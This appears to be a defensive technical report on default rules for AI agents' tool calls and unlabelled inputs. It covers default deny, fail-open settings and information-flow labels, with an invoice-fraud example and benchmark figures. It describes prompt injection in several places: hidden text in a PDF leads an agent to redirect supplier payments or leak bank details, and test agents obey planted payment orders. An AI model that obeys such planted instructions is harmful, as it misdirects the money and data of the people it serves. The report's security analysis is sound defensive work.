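# Default security settings for AI agents facing unclassified inputs and commands

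## What a default decides when no rule applies

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. A tool is any function that reaches beyond the model, such as one that opens a file, runs a command, sends a message or moves money. Each request the agent makes to use a tool is a tool call. An agent acts on its own output, often many times before anyone checks, whereas a chatbot's wrong answer has no effect until a person acts on it.

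The organisation that runs an agent usually writes a security policy for it, a set of rules about which tool calls may run and which data may go where. No policy covers every case. For example, someone may add a tool without writing a rule for it, or a document may arrive from an unfamiliar address. The default is what the system does when no rule applies. Some organisations choose it carefully, while others keep the vendor's setting.

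In this report, an input or command is "unclassified" if no label or rule in the agent's policy covers it. The term does not refer to government secrecy grades. A stranger's public brochure and a confidential payroll file that nobody has labelled are both unclassified in this sense.

### Where the check sits

A language model takes in its user's request and the material it works on as one stream of text, and it can't reliably tell the two apart. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this weakness by placing instructions in content the agent will read, so that the agent follows them instead of its user. An attacker could use this method to make an agent with payment permissions pay the wrong person, without stealing a password. Microsoft (2026) warns that someone who can influence how an agent plans its actions may cause harm "entirely within the agent's allowed permissions", where traditional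 controls have trouble detecting it.

Designers put a check outside the model because text that influences the model does not change the check's code. This check, called the enforcement point, permits or refuses each tool call before it runs. It can apply the rules itself or query another program, the decision point, which often runs on a separate policy server. *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026), a draft from the standards body OASIS for writing access rules, separates these roles. One component requests a decision and enforces it, while the other evaluates the policy and returns the decision.

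Microsoft describes such a sequence for Copilot Studio, its product for building agents. A user sends a prompt, and the agent draws up a plan listing the tools it will use and the input for each. Before anything runs, Copilot Studio sends the plan, the prompt and the chat history to an outside monitoring service. According to Microsoft's setup guide, it also sends the outputs of earlier tools and the agent's reasoning for choosing the current one. The service has one second to reply. According to Microsoft's developer pages, it answers "approve" or "block", and the agent invokes the tool only if it is approved. After a block, the agent stops and tells the user.

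An enforcement point can rely on a list of rules or on a permission classifier, a second model that decides whether a proposed tool call may run. Both make two kinds of error. A false refusal blocks a harmless action, and a missed danger lets a harmful one through.

### Three places where the policy runs out

A trust label records how far an organisation trusts the source of a piece of data, but some data arrives without one. A company might label its own contracts as trusted and web pages as untrusted, then receive a file from a sender it hasn't classified. The default determines whether the agent treats that file as trusted or untrusted. In systems that carry labels over from inputs to outputs, it also determines the label on the agent's next output.

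Sometimes a command or tool matches no rule. Policies commonly use an allowlist of what they permit or a denylist of what they forbid, and a new tool may be on neither. The system refuses an unmatched command or tool under default deny and permits it under default allow.

The check can also fail to return a valid verdict, for example because the policy server is down, its answer comes too late, or a permission classifier returns something the enforcement point cannot parse. A system is fail-open if it lets the action go ahead in these cases and fail-closed if it refuses.

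Engineers of ordinary access control have long distinguished a missing rule from a broken check. OASIS defines four results: Permit, Deny, NotApplicable for a request that no policy covers, and Indeterminate for an evaluation that could not reach a result. If the server never replies, the enforcement point receives none of these and must act without a result.

A programmer on an OASIS mailing list asked how to handle NotApplicable. His web application raised an exception for anything except Permit. It logged a Deny as a warning but a NotApplicable as an error, because he took it to mean that the policy was missing or something worse had happened. He was told that the answer "depends on the 'bias'" of the enforcement point. Most implementers refuse unless they hold a specific permit, some prefer the opposite, and the standard accommodates both. Logging the two results differently can be useful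 with either bias, because it lets the operator distinguish cases that somebody considered from those that nobody did.

### The principles of 1975

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles for computers shared by many people. One is "fail-safe defaults", which they credit to a suggestion by E. Glaser in 1965: "Base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." Under this principle, access is denied unless a request meets conditions the designer has specified. Levchenko (2017), in *Principles*, reprinted the page for a university course in computer security.

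"The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" gives two reasons to deny access by default. First, designers of a large system will give some objects too little thought, and the default keeps those objects closed. Second, a mistake in a mechanism that grants permission tends to cause refusals, which people notice quickly because they cannot open their own files. If the mechanism instead works by excluding people, a mistake tends to let someone in, and this may go unnoticed in normal use.

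That reasoning depends on someone being there to notice a wrong refusal. When an agent works through a queue overnight, no user is at the keyboard, and a wrong refusal may go unnoticed until morning. Wrong refusals are probably still noticed sooner than wrong approvals, since a payment that did not go out shows up sooner than a leaked file, but the difference is smaller than it was for a person at a terminal.

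Saltzer and Schroeder applied the principle to a mechanism's underlying implementation as well as its outward appearance. A policy that refuses unknown commands satisfies only half of the principle if the code around it lets them through whenever an error occurs.

Complete mediation, another of the eight design principles, requires the system to check every access to every object for authority. This includes accesses during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance, when a check is most likely to be missing. Saltzer and Schroeder were suspicious of programs that save time by remembering an earlier approval, because the authority may have changed since. The principle also requires a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. This is hard with agents, because the enforcement point receives a tool call from the agent, and the call alone does not show whether the user's wish or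 a stranger's document prompted it.

Least privilege is the principle that every program and user should have only the privileges the job needs. This limits the damage from an accident and reduces the number of programs to audit when something goes wrong. It also leaves fewer cases for a default to decide, since a tool the agent does not have needs no rule.

*A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* (Smith, 2012) found that least privilege had become standard security practice, while complete mediation had not caught on. Copilot Studio's outside check leaves gaps in mediation. Microsoft runs it only for agents in which a generative model selects the tools, and skips it for older "classic" agents. *Microsoft Copilot Studio Collector*, a manual from the security vendor CrowdStrike, adds that the check happens before a tool runs and that CrowdStrike's product does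 not scan what the tool returns. Yet tool output is one of the main routes by which unlabelled content reaches an agent.

Refusing by default also has risks. Saltzer and Schroeder listed three kinds of security violation: unauthorised release of information, unauthorised modification of information, and unauthorised denial of use. By their definition, a system that an outsider can provoke into refusing everything has a security fault. They also described their principles as warnings, not absolute rules. A design that violates one deserves a careful second look, but may turn out to be acceptable.

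### The robustness principle

The engineers who built the Internet faced a different problem. Programs written by strangers had to work together, although the specifications could be read in more than one way. Jon Postel answered with a rule in the RFC Editor's *DoD standard Transmission Control Protocol* (1980) that became known as the robustness principle, or Postel's law: "be conservative in what you do, be liberal in what you accept from others." Allman (2011) writes in *The Robustness Principle Reconsidered* that its purpose was to maximise interoperability between network services.

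RFC 1122, a later rulebook for Internet hosts, applied Postel's robustness principle to values that a specification doesn't list. If a protocol defines four error codes, the software must not break when a fifth shows up; it may log the unknown code and should carry on. This is close to the opposite of fail-safe defaults, because the designer assumes the list is incomplete and makes the program tolerate unlisted values. Sassaman, Patterson and Bratus (2012) point out in *A Patch for Postel's Robustness Principle* that under RFC 1122 programmers were also supposed to assume a network full of malevolent senders rather than trust their input.

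They also explain that the fifth error code is safe to tolerate because it occupies a fixed-length field, a program can read it without ambiguity, and it does not change the meaning of the rest of the message. More complex formats lack these properties, and telling a valid input from a malicious one can become impossible in principle. Their amendment replaces "be liberal" with "be definite about what you accept".

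Unlike a fixed-length error code, an invoice in ordinary prose can contain a sentence that changes how an agent interprets every other sentence, and no grammar separates legitimate invoices from hostile ones. Postel's rule could still hold in part. Its first half, on being conservative in what one does, is consistent with default deny for tool calls, and a designer could let an agent read almost anything while restricting what it may do. The rule conflicts with Saltzer and Schroeder because what an agent reads directly affects what it does.

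Thomson and Schinazi (2023) have since qualified the principle in *Maintaining Robust Protocols*, written for the Internet Architecture Board. They write that tolerating unexpected input is no longer best practice in all scenarios. When programs silently accept a fault, later programs have to accept it too to work with them, and the fault becomes an unofficial standard. They recommend fixing the specification instead, when its maintainers can update it. Permissions may well behave in a similar way. Once staff depend on a tool call that no rule covers, writing a rule for it risks breaking their work.

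### The default rule and the failure mode are separate choices

A "secure default" involves at least two settings, because deciding what happens when no rule applies does not decide what happens when a check fails. Copilot Studio customers control both. Microsoft lets an organisation connect a commercial detection service or write its own, and a separate setting controls what happens when the service returns an error or replies too late. This setting defaults to "allow", but an administrator can change it to "block". The combinations below follow from these options. The home-made allowlist is a hypothetical example, not a customer Microsoft describes.

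| | Fail-closed: error setting on "block" | Fail-open: error setting on "allow" |
|---|---|---|
| **Default deny** | A home-made service approves only the tools on its allowlist. An unlisted tool never runs, and during an outage no tool runs at all. | The same service, with the error setting left as shipped. An unlisted tool is off limits until the service crashes, and then it runs. |
| **Default allow** | A detection service blocks only what looks suspicious. An unfamiliar but harmless tool runs on an ordinary day and stops during an outage. | The same detection service, with the error setting left as shipped. The unfamiliar tool runs on an ordinary day and during an outage. |

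People misjudge the top right cell. An organisation there can truthfully claim to refuse everything it has not approved, but only while the service is up.

Microsoft's documentation is ambiguous about slow replies. It describes the error setting as covering a service that "doesn't respond in time", but according to a note that doesn't mention the setting, a tool runs if no decision arrives within one second. According to CrowdStrike's manual, the configured choice, allow or block, also applies to timeouts. If Microsoft's note is literally right, the left-hand column of the table protects against errors but not delays. The feature is in preview and Microsoft says it may change, so administrators would do well to test it.

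### An invoice from an unknown sender

Suppose a company runs an agent that pays its suppliers. The agent can read the invoice mailbox, look up suppliers and pay registered ones. Since the last accounting software update, it can also edit supplier records. On a Friday evening, a PDF invoice for €18,400 arrives from an address that isn't in the company's files, with a request for payment into a new bank account by Monday.

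The PDF has no trust label. The company could have set the agent to handle it like any other supplier's document, to read it but then work under tighter limits, or to leave it closed until someone labels it. A document like this could come from a genuine supplier that has just changed its bank and email provider, or from a fraudster who may have injected text into it.

An agent might propose a tool call that adds a new account to a supplier's record, based on something it has read. The policy has rules for payments and lookups but none for editing records, because nobody reviewed it after an update. Default deny would refuse the call, and default allow would run it. The company might instead have a permission classifier judge such calls, or have a person approve them if someone is available at the time.

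The enforcement point has to query the policy server to determine whether any rule matches. Here the server times out, so the failure mode determines the outcome before the default rule can apply. A fail-open system writes the new account to the record, even if the company believes it runs default deny. A fail-closed system stops the call, even if the company runs default allow and the call would normally have gone through. The enforcement point can retry, but if the server still doesn't respond a few seconds later, the failure mode again determines the outcome.

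If the call stops, eleven invoices from long-standing suppliers are still in the queue, also due on Monday. The agent's fallback, the reduced set of actions it keeps after a check fails or refuses it repeatedly, determines what it may do about them. It could continue reading and drafting payments without sending any. It could keep paying suppliers it has paid before, though each payment would normally need a verdict from the same unresponsive server. Or it could halt, message the accounts department, and leave all twelve invoices unpaid.

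## The case for refusing commands that no rule allows

Default deny would keep the invoice agent from using its new tool for editing supplier records until somebody wrote a rule allowing it. The argument for this setting is that a policy's author can list the few things an agent must do for its job, but not everything it might do wrong.

### Why denylists are incomplete

Many agents have access to a shell, a program that runs text commands on a computer and offers many ways to produce the same effect. An agent can destroy a file by running the usual deletion command, running a script that deletes it, or using another program to overwrite it. A denylist has to cover every such method, including those that use software installed later. An allowlist only has to cover the commands the job needs, and people tend to notice a missing one because it is wrongly refused, as Saltzer and Schroeder argued.

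Home-made checks often search a command for a forbidden word. The documentation of actionguard, a small programming library for checking tool calls, contrasts such checks with its own default of refusing any call that no policy explicitly allows. The operator cares about what a command does, but a word search examines how it is spelled, and in a shell the two are only loosely connected.

New tools make the gap wider. An update can add several at once, and a denylist from last year can't mention them.

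Default deny offers little protection if the allowlist includes a program that can run other code, because that permits nearly everything. Agents that operate a web browser pose a similar problem because they act through clicks and keystrokes, which don't reliably show what an action will do. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, argue that it makes no sense to write policies for clicks and keystrokes. They point to ceLLMate, which instead checks the browser's messages to web servers, where an action has a recognisable meaning. Default deny works best with narrow tools such as "pay a registered supplier", because the enforcement point can determine from the tool's name and arguments what a call will do.

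In September 2026, Gee Rittenhouse, who oversees several security products at Amazon Web Services, and Eric Johnson, a fellow at the security training organisation SANS Institute, issued guidance for companies running or building AI agents. According to Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control*, they call default deny at the tool call the most critical architectural pattern for securing agents. They recommend checking every call with a policy engine, and suggest Cedar or Open Policy Agent for doing this at scale. They would send high-impact actions to a person however high the system's confidence, and let low-impact actions run unattended when confidence is high.

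Help Net Security adds that the refusal still works when an attacker's text is steering the model. It also works during the 30 days or more that the guidance sets aside for learning an agent's normal behaviour. The ranking is expert judgement, and AWS has a commercial interest in the ranking because it created Cedar and sells a service based on Cedar.

### How the enforcement point decides

The enforcement point begins by looking for rules that match the proposed call. Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, give an exact definition of a match. Each tool declares its effects, such as sending a message to a given address, and a permission matches an effect if

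action = α, resource ∈ R, argument names ⊆ K, and χ(arguments) is true.

Here α is the action the permission covers and R is the set of resources it covers, such as one email address. K lists the arguments the call may contain, so a call with an extra argument does not match. χ stands for limits on their values, such as an amount between 0 and 500. A separate declaration lists the operations each agent may use, so the decision also depends on which agent makes the call. Each permission also has a quota of one use unless the author sets another number, and failed attempts count toward it.

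Several rules may match the same call and conflict. In Agenra and actionguard, a matching deny overrides any allow. Redpanda's *Agentic Data Plane*, a commercial product, follows the same convention: a "forbid" overrides whatever a user's role granted. This prevents anyone from accidentally canceling a prohibition by adding a permission. Other systems rank rules by priority or specificity, so that a narrow permission can make an exception to a broad ban. That is convenient, but whoever writes the rules has to keep the ranking in mind with every new one.

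If no rule matches, the default applies. Leaving aside quotas and approvals, default deny comes to this:

run the call ⇔ at least one allow matches and no deny matches.

Default allow drops the first condition. A default can also send the call to a person. The sample file of Agent Policy, a toolkit for writing such rules, has one rule that permits three read-only tools and another that refuses shell commands when the agent runs in the background, and it sends all other calls to a person.

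Agenra can also return the verdict "Pause", which keeps a call from running when an allow rule matches but still depends on an unmet requirement. Even when an allow rule matches, Agenra can refuse the call if an argument came from the wrong source or an earlier step is missing from the history.

### The unlisted tool in the invoice example

A policy for the invoice agent could be as short as this:

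```
allow  read_invoice_mail  if caller = invoice_agent
allow  look_up_supplier   if caller = invoice_agent
allow  pay_supplier       if caller = invoice_agent
                          and account is on the supplier's record
                          and amount <= 25,000 euros
deny   pay_supplier       if account changed in the last 14 days
otherwise refuse
```

After reading the PDF from the unknown sender, the agent proposes a call to `edit_supplier_record` with the new account number. The enforcement point looks for a rule that allows a tool with that name, finds none and refuses the call, without having to work out whether the sender is a fraudster. The agent receives an error and might then try to pay the new account directly. The payment rule covers only accounts already on the supplier's record, so the enforcement point would refuse that call as well.

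Under default allow, the edit runs because no rule forbids it. The new account is now on the supplier's record, so a payment of €18,400 to it satisfies the payment rule. Only the 14-day ban delays the payment. An author who hadn't thought of the ban would lose the money that Friday evening, even though the payment rule worked as written.

Default deny has a drawback here too. If a genuine supplier has changed banks, an employee has to find that out and edit the record by hand.

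### What recent systems do with an unmatched call

Researchers published several gates of this kind in 2026, but most are not fully default deny. Agenra is the clearest example of one that is. Every effect needs a permission from the user's list and another from a separate ceiling set by the application. If the user permits two messages and the application permits one, Agenra refuses the second.

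Shivakumar and colleagues wrote Agenra's core in Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs about a program. They proved, among other things, that both lists cover every effect the core admits and that no permission exceeds its quota. The proofs do not cover the Python code that translates policies for the core, and they depend on each tool's effects being declared accurately. In one test, the researchers left out some of a tool's effects when registering it, and the monitor allowed an undeclared deletion.

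SEAGENT, the access control system described in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026), allows any action that matches none of its rules. Its access control is mandatory, meaning that the agents it governs cannot change the rules. The paper labels each tool by what it acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive it is, and how private and trustworthy its output is. SEAGENT tracks how information flows between users, agents and tools, and checks that path against its rules, starting with the most specific. One sample rule blocks sensitive write and execute tools once unfiltered outside content has reached the agent.

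Rules about labels can cover a tool that did not exist when the author wrote them. In the invoice example, the sample rule would stop the edit to the supplier's record only if someone had labelled the new tool as a sensitive write; otherwise the rule would not match, and the edit would go through. The rule would also stop the agent from paying anyone after it had read the invoice mailbox. Reading invoices and paying them is the agent's whole job, so the company would need an exception.

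In AgentDojo, a set of simulated prompt-injection attacks, 39.14% of attacks succeeded against an unprotected agent and none succeeded against SEAGENT, a default-allow system. A default-allow system can therefore stop every attack in a benchmark. However, Ji and colleagues had a language model label all 74 tools beforehand and had people check the labels, so the test included no unreviewed tools. On a different benchmark, API-Bank, the false-refusal rate was zero for tasks with one or two tools and 5.13% for tasks with three or more.

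In *AgentGuard* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a central server decides whether to allow a tool call, deny it or send it for review. Its policies can refer to the agent's identity, the tool's attributes and arguments, the target address and the session history. A developer can connect an existing agent with about ten lines of code. Luo and colleagues report no test results and do not specify what happens to a call that matches no policy.

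*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) presents a system that turns a written policy into rules. The three work for Corners, which owns the software and has not released it, so their results are a company's study of its own product. A language model reads the policy and proposes rules, ordinary code repairs or rejects the faulty ones, and a gate applies the remaining rules without consulting a model. Each rule covers a list of named tools. A tool that no rule covers runs freely, so NOMOS would not refuse the new editing tool unless someone recompiled the policy with that tool included.

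NOMOS is still a useful test of default deny, because some of its rules apply the principle to a tool's arguments. Its banking policy, for instance, lets the agent send money only to recipients whom the user named or who appear in the account's transaction history. The gate refuses all others, including any that nobody anticipated.

### Attack rates and completed tasks

AgentDojo gives an agent ordinary tasks in four simulated settings: banking, Slack messaging, travel booking and office work. It plants instructions in the content the agent reads and checks whether the attacker's goal was achieved. Each test pairs one user task with one attacker goal. For banking, Yu and colleagues combined 16 tasks with nine goals and ran each pair twice, for a total of 288 runs. AgentDojo has no written policies, so they wrote a one-page policy for each setting, and NOMOS compiled each policy into three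 or four rules. The agent in the table below used Gemma 4 26B, an open model that a company can run on its own machines.

| Setting | Attack success, no gate | Attack success with gate, reported | Attack success with gate, executed | Tasks completed without attack, no gate | Tasks completed without attack, with gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 46.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| Slack | 70.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 90.5% | 14.3% |
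| Travel | 10.0% | 3.6% | 0.7% | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| Office work | 7.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 87.5% | 65.0% |

In 122 of the 288 banking pairs, the agent issued a call that would have helped the attacker, and the gate refused it every time. The model's caution therefore does not explain the zero for banking.

"Reported" attacks are those that AgentDojo counts as successes. "Executed" attacks are the reported ones in which a harmful tool call actually ran. The two differ because AgentDojo doesn't always score attacks by their effect on the simulated world. Four of the five reported travel attacks only required the agent to recommend a hotel in its answer, which a gate on tool calls can't block. The gap was larger with a second model, Llama 3.3 70B, for which AgentDojo counted 10.5% of the Slack pairs as successes. All of these had the same goal, which AgentDojo scores by the calls an agent attempts.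 The gate refused all of those calls, and the attacker's account was never added to the workspace.

The executed figure can also be too low, because it leaves out harm that falls short of the attacker's exact goal. In 8 of the 288 banking pairs, the Gemma agent obeyed an injected order to pay but sent the money to someone already in the transaction history, and the gate allowed it. The Llama agent did this in 11 of 140 pairs and sent $41,250 in total. An allowlist of known payees stops payments to strangers, but it doesn't stop payments to known payees that the user didn't want.

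The drop in the share of tasks completed ranged from 5 percentage points in travel to 76 in Slack. The losses in travel and banking are small enough to be due to chance, but those in Slack and office work are not. Yu and colleagues explain the difference by how often the agent's legitimate work involves targets it found by reading. A bank customer usually pays someone she has named or paid before. A Slack user may ask the agent to summarise an article that a colleague posted, which requires opening a link the user never typed. The rule can't distinguish that link from an attacker's, so it blocks both.

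One fault in the Slack rules illustrates the case for default deny. Before a final repair, NOMOS had attached a prohibition to tools that lacked the argument the prohibition was supposed to inspect. The prohibition therefore never applied, and attacks ran in 15 of 105 pairs without any sign that the rule was faulty. The same mistake in a permission would have caused refusals, which are easier to notice. After the repair, no attacks ran, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 57.1% to 14.3%.

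The results may overstate how well NOMOS works. Yu and colleagues wrote the policies themselves, and they acknowledge that several clauses for Slack, travel and office work name the things the attacks target. They also revised the banking policy after its first version caused too many ordinary tasks to fail.

### Hiding a tool or refusing the call

An operator can also apply the principle of least privilege by leaving a tool off the list that the model receives, which makes the model unlikely to call it. The model might still get the tool's name from a document and try to call it, so the enforcement point has to refuse the call.

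Hiding tools is too coarse a defense when the agent needs them. The invoice agent can't work without its payment tool, but an attacker can misuse that tool whenever it is available. A check on each call can permit a payment to a known supplier and refuse one to an unknown recipient. Yu and colleagues compared their gate with AgentDojo's filter, which limits the tools available for each task. In the banking tests, 11.8% of attacks succeeded with the filter and none with the gate. Without an attack, the agent completed 58.3% of its tasks with the filter and 70.8% with the gate.

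Hiding a tool that the agent never needs doesn't stop it from completing any tasks. But refusing calls to the tool still has one advantage over hiding it, because each attempted call leaves a record. If the invoice agent tries to edit a supplier's bank details, the attempt may be the first sign of an injected instruction. A company that hides the editing tool loses most of those warnings.

### Who writes the rules

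The main objection to default deny is that someone has to write the permissions. A phone app's developer knows what the app is for and chooses its permissions in advance. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that no developer can do this for an agent, because its job is whatever the user types next. In their example, a user asks an agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site for managing software projects. The right policy would let the agent open that issue and comment on it, and would block access to everything else in the user's account. Few users would write such a policy for a one-line request. The next request might be to summarise the same issue, which needs different permissions, and by then the agent will have read text from strangers.

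One reply is that a language model can derive the permissions from the request, as an earlier system, Progent, does for each task. When Yu and colleagues ran Progent on the banking tests with the same Gemma model, attack success fell from 46.5% to 5.6%, and the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 79.2% to 62.5%. They are comparing a rival with their own product, and they note that Progent's developers reported better figures, with 1.0% attack success and a drop of about three points in task completion.

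Twelve of the 16 remaining attacks came from two tasks in which the user asked the agent to pay a bill without naming the account. A policy derived from such a request can't specify the account, because the request doesn't contain it. The invoice example has the same gap, since the account number is in the PDF, which the company has reason to doubt. NOMOS stopped the attacker's payments in these tasks, but in one of them it also refused the genuine payment, whose account number appeared only in the bill.

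A company with written procedures can instead derive the rules from them. Yu and colleagues tested this on τ²-bench, a simulated customer service benchmark with its own airline and retail policies. NOMOS cut the share of state-changing calls that broke the policy from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the retailer, with no significant loss in completed tasks. Most of the remaining retail violations involved clauses or tools that the compiled rules did not cover.

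The derived rules needed a lot of checking. Of the rules that the model first proposed, 29 of 79 for the airline and 7 of 53 for the retailer could not work as written. One was meant to enforce the instruction to authenticate customers before doing anything else, but it blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two tools that perform authentication. Another rule, from a telecoms trial, passed these checks even though it reversed the policy. The policy required an agent to confirm that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the rule forbade payment requests whenever a bill was overdue. Yu and colleagues found the error by replaying old conversations, in which the rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests.

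People also have to prepare the vocabulary of conditions from which NOMOS builds its rules, so the compiler reduces the work of writing a policy but doesn't eliminate it. When the compiler overlooks a restriction, that restriction goes unenforced without warning. Under default deny, the compiler would produce permissions instead, so an overlooked clause would usually mean a missing permission, and the agent would stop. An overlooked exception to a permission would do harm under either default.

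The objection is manageable for an agent with a narrow job, such as paying invoices. The accounts department already knows whom it pays and who may change a supplier's details, and a handful of rules can express most of that. For a general assistant whose tasks change every hour, nobody has shown that derived permissions can stop attacks without also blocking legitimate work.

Even a good policy needs upkeep, and a change meant to loosen it can block actions it used to allow. Shivakumar and colleagues describe a policy with two permissions, one to delete file A once and one to delete file B once. The policy's author widens the permission for B to cover either file. If the agent now deletes A first, Agenra counts that deletion against the widened permission, leaving only the permission for A. The agent can then no longer delete B, but it can delete A a second time, which nobody intended. Agenra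 includes a checker for such revisions. In a test on 51 revisions written by its developers, the checker approved all 21 that kept existing work running and none of the 30 that broke some of it.

The checker confirms only that old work still runs, so it can approve a revision that permits something harmful. If the invoice company adds a rule on Monday that lets the agent edit supplier records, every payment that worked on Friday will still work. But the payment rule accepts any account on the supplier's record, so the agent could now add an account there and send money to it.

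## The case for distrusting content from unlabelled sources

A rule that lets the invoice company's agent edit supplier records permits an edit prompted by a stranger's PDF as well as one requested by the accounts department. People who distrust unlabelled content want the enforcement point to check the source of the request as well as the call itself, and to treat any source that nobody has assessed as hostile.

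### Refusing to read and reading under restrictions

A company can block the agent from reading unlisted sources, or it can let the agent read anything, label what it reads, and restrict what it may do afterwards. People often confuse these two policies, although they rule out different tasks.

Unit 42's *Navigating Security Tradeoffs of AI Agents*, a 2026 article from the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, recommends excluding outside content for an internal agent that answers employees' questions about the workplace. An agent that can open only the organisation's own domains doesn't take in third-party text, whereas unrestricted web search exposes it to anything published online. This defence doesn't depend on a model recognising an attack. It is simple, because the enforcement point checks one address before the read and tracks nothing afterwards. It also prevents some harm that a check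 on tool calls can't, such as the planted hotel recommendations in Yu and colleagues' travel tests.

Excluding unlisted sources makes open web research impossible, since its point is to find pages that nobody has listed. The invoice agent couldn't open the PDF either. Every new supplier starts as an unknown sender, so an employee would have to handle the first invoice from each one. A list of domains is also coarse, because a listed site may carry comments that anyone can write.

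Labelling keeps most of this work possible. The agent can read the PDF, note the amount and the due date, and draft a message to the accounts department, but it can't let the PDF decide a payment. This restriction also rules out tasks in which outside text legitimately determines what the agent does next. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) mentions agents that need to follow external documentation. An agent that installs a program by following the instructions on the developer's website is acting on instructions from a web page, as it would be if a prompt injection there had succeeded.

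### How labels travel

Designers call the second policy information-flow control. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* divides it into labelling, propagation and checking.

Every item the agent takes in gets a label with two parts. Integrity records whether the source is trusted (T) or untrusted (U). Confidentiality records who may see the item, either as a level, such as public or secret, or as a list of readers.

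When the agent produces something new, the result takes the most restrictive label among its inputs. Computer scientists call this operation a join and write it ⊔:

T ⊔ U = U

A summary of nine trusted contracts and one stranger's letter is therefore untrusted. For lists of readers, the join keeps only the people who appear on every list. In Microsoft's example, an agent is answering Alex's email. A message from Priya contains quarterly sales figures, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see them yet, has written as well. Once the agent has read both messages, any reply it drafts has the label

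{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

and the enforcement point won't let the agent send it to Marco on its own. There is no attacker in this case, only an agent that might have mixed up what it knew. The label applies even if the draft doesn't mention sales, because nobody can reliably tell which inputs a language model used, and the system assumes it used all of them.

Before a tool call runs, the enforcement point compares its labels with the tool's policy. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, define the comparison exactly. The call has a label ℓ, taken from everything the model had seen when it chose the call, and each argument has its own label ℓᵢ. The policy sets a ceiling π for each of them. The call complies if

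ℓ ⊑ π_tool and ℓᵢ ⊑ πᵢ for every argument i,

where ⊑ means "no more restricted than". Separate labels for the call and its arguments make some useful tasks possible. A policy can require that the decision to send a message and the choice of recipient come from trusted data, and still accept a message body taken from the web.

### A published rule applied to the invoice

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, write such policies in Datalog, a language for querying databases. In Datalog, ":-" means "if" and a comma means "and". Their monitor, FORGE, records every message, tool call and tool result as an event, along with the earlier events it may depend on. One of their rules prevents leaks:

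```
Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

FORGE blocks an action if it sends something outside the organisation, untrusted input has influenced it, and it carries sensitive data. Two more rules spread the taint from one event to the next:

```
Tainted(e) :- UntrustedInput(e).
Tainted(e) :- DependsOn(e, e'), Tainted(e').
```

`HasSecret` spreads in the same way, starting from `SensitiveInput`.

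Suppose the invoice agent may also answer suppliers' emails. It reads the PDF, looks up some suppliers, and then, because of text hidden in the PDF, proposes a reply to the sender that contains other suppliers' bank details. The company labels unknown senders untrusted by default and its supplier data sensitive, so FORGE has these facts:

```
UntrustedInput(pdf).
SensitiveInput(supplier_data).
ExternalSend(reply).
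DependsOn(reply, pdf).
DependsOn(reply, supplier_data).
```

The PDF is tainted because it is untrusted input, and the reply is tainted because it depends on the PDF. The reply also carries a secret because it depends on secret data. Since the reply is an external send, all three conditions hold and FORGE blocks it.

If the company has set no default for unlabelled inputs and nobody has labelled the PDF, the first fact is missing, even though the sender is still unknown. Datalog treats anything it can't derive as false, so a missing `UntrustedInput(pdf)` has the same effect as declaring the PDF trusted. FORGE can't derive `Tainted(reply)`, and the rule no longer applies. FORGE then looks for a rule that allows the reply and, if there is none, uses the company's default decision. A company that relies on blocking rules will have set this to "allow", so the agent sends the bank details. Setting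 it to "deny" would block the reply only if no broader rule allowed replies to suppliers, and an agent whose job includes answering suppliers probably needs such a rule.

The company could avoid the problem by listing the sources it trusts and treating the rest as tainted:

```
Tainted(e) :- Document(e), not TrustedSource(e).
```

If an agent distrusts content from unlabelled sources by default, a forgotten label would cause a refusal instead of a leak. Palumbo and colleagues similarly use "not" in a rule that blocks a protected call when no approval is on record.

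Their leak rule wouldn't stop the fraud in the original example, however the company labelled the PDF. Adding a bank account to a supplier's record sends nothing outside the company, so the rule's first condition isn't met. The company would need something like SEAGENT's rule against sensitive actions after the agent has read outside content. Such a rule could also block the eleven payments to long-standing suppliers if the agent handled all twelve invoices in one session.

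### Obeying and sending need opposite defaults

The leak rule also fails when the other label is missing. If the company labels the PDF untrusted but forgets to label the supplier data, FORGE can't derive `HasSecret(reply)`, and the bank details leak again.

The risk from an unlabelled item depends on what the agent does with it. An agent could obey instructions in a stranger's brochure, so the safe assumption is that the brochure is untrusted. It could also send a payroll file to someone, and marking the file as untrusted wouldn't prevent that, so the safe assumption there is that the file is secret. Since the system can't tell which kind of item it has without a label, it should treat every unlabelled item as both untrusted and secret. This means the agent can't forward even a harmless brochure to a customer until somebody labels it or approves the message.

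Both assumptions go back to models of military and government computing from the 1970s. The Bell–LaPadula model protects secrets with two rules, "no read up" and "no write down". Palumbo and colleagues applied them to an agent, which could read only files at or below its clearance and send email only to recipients with the same or higher clearance. The Biba model reverses these rules to protect integrity, so a program may not read data less trustworthy than itself or write to data more trustworthy than itself. The cautious default for an unknown document is therefore the highest secrecy level under Bell–LaPadula and the lowest integrity level under Biba.

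Biba also described a milder version, in which a program may read anything, but its trust level drops to that of the least trusted thing it has read. His strict version corresponds to excluding sources, and the milder one to labelling them. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) applies the milder version to agents. After an agent fetches a page from an unknown site, the integrity label of the whole run includes that site.

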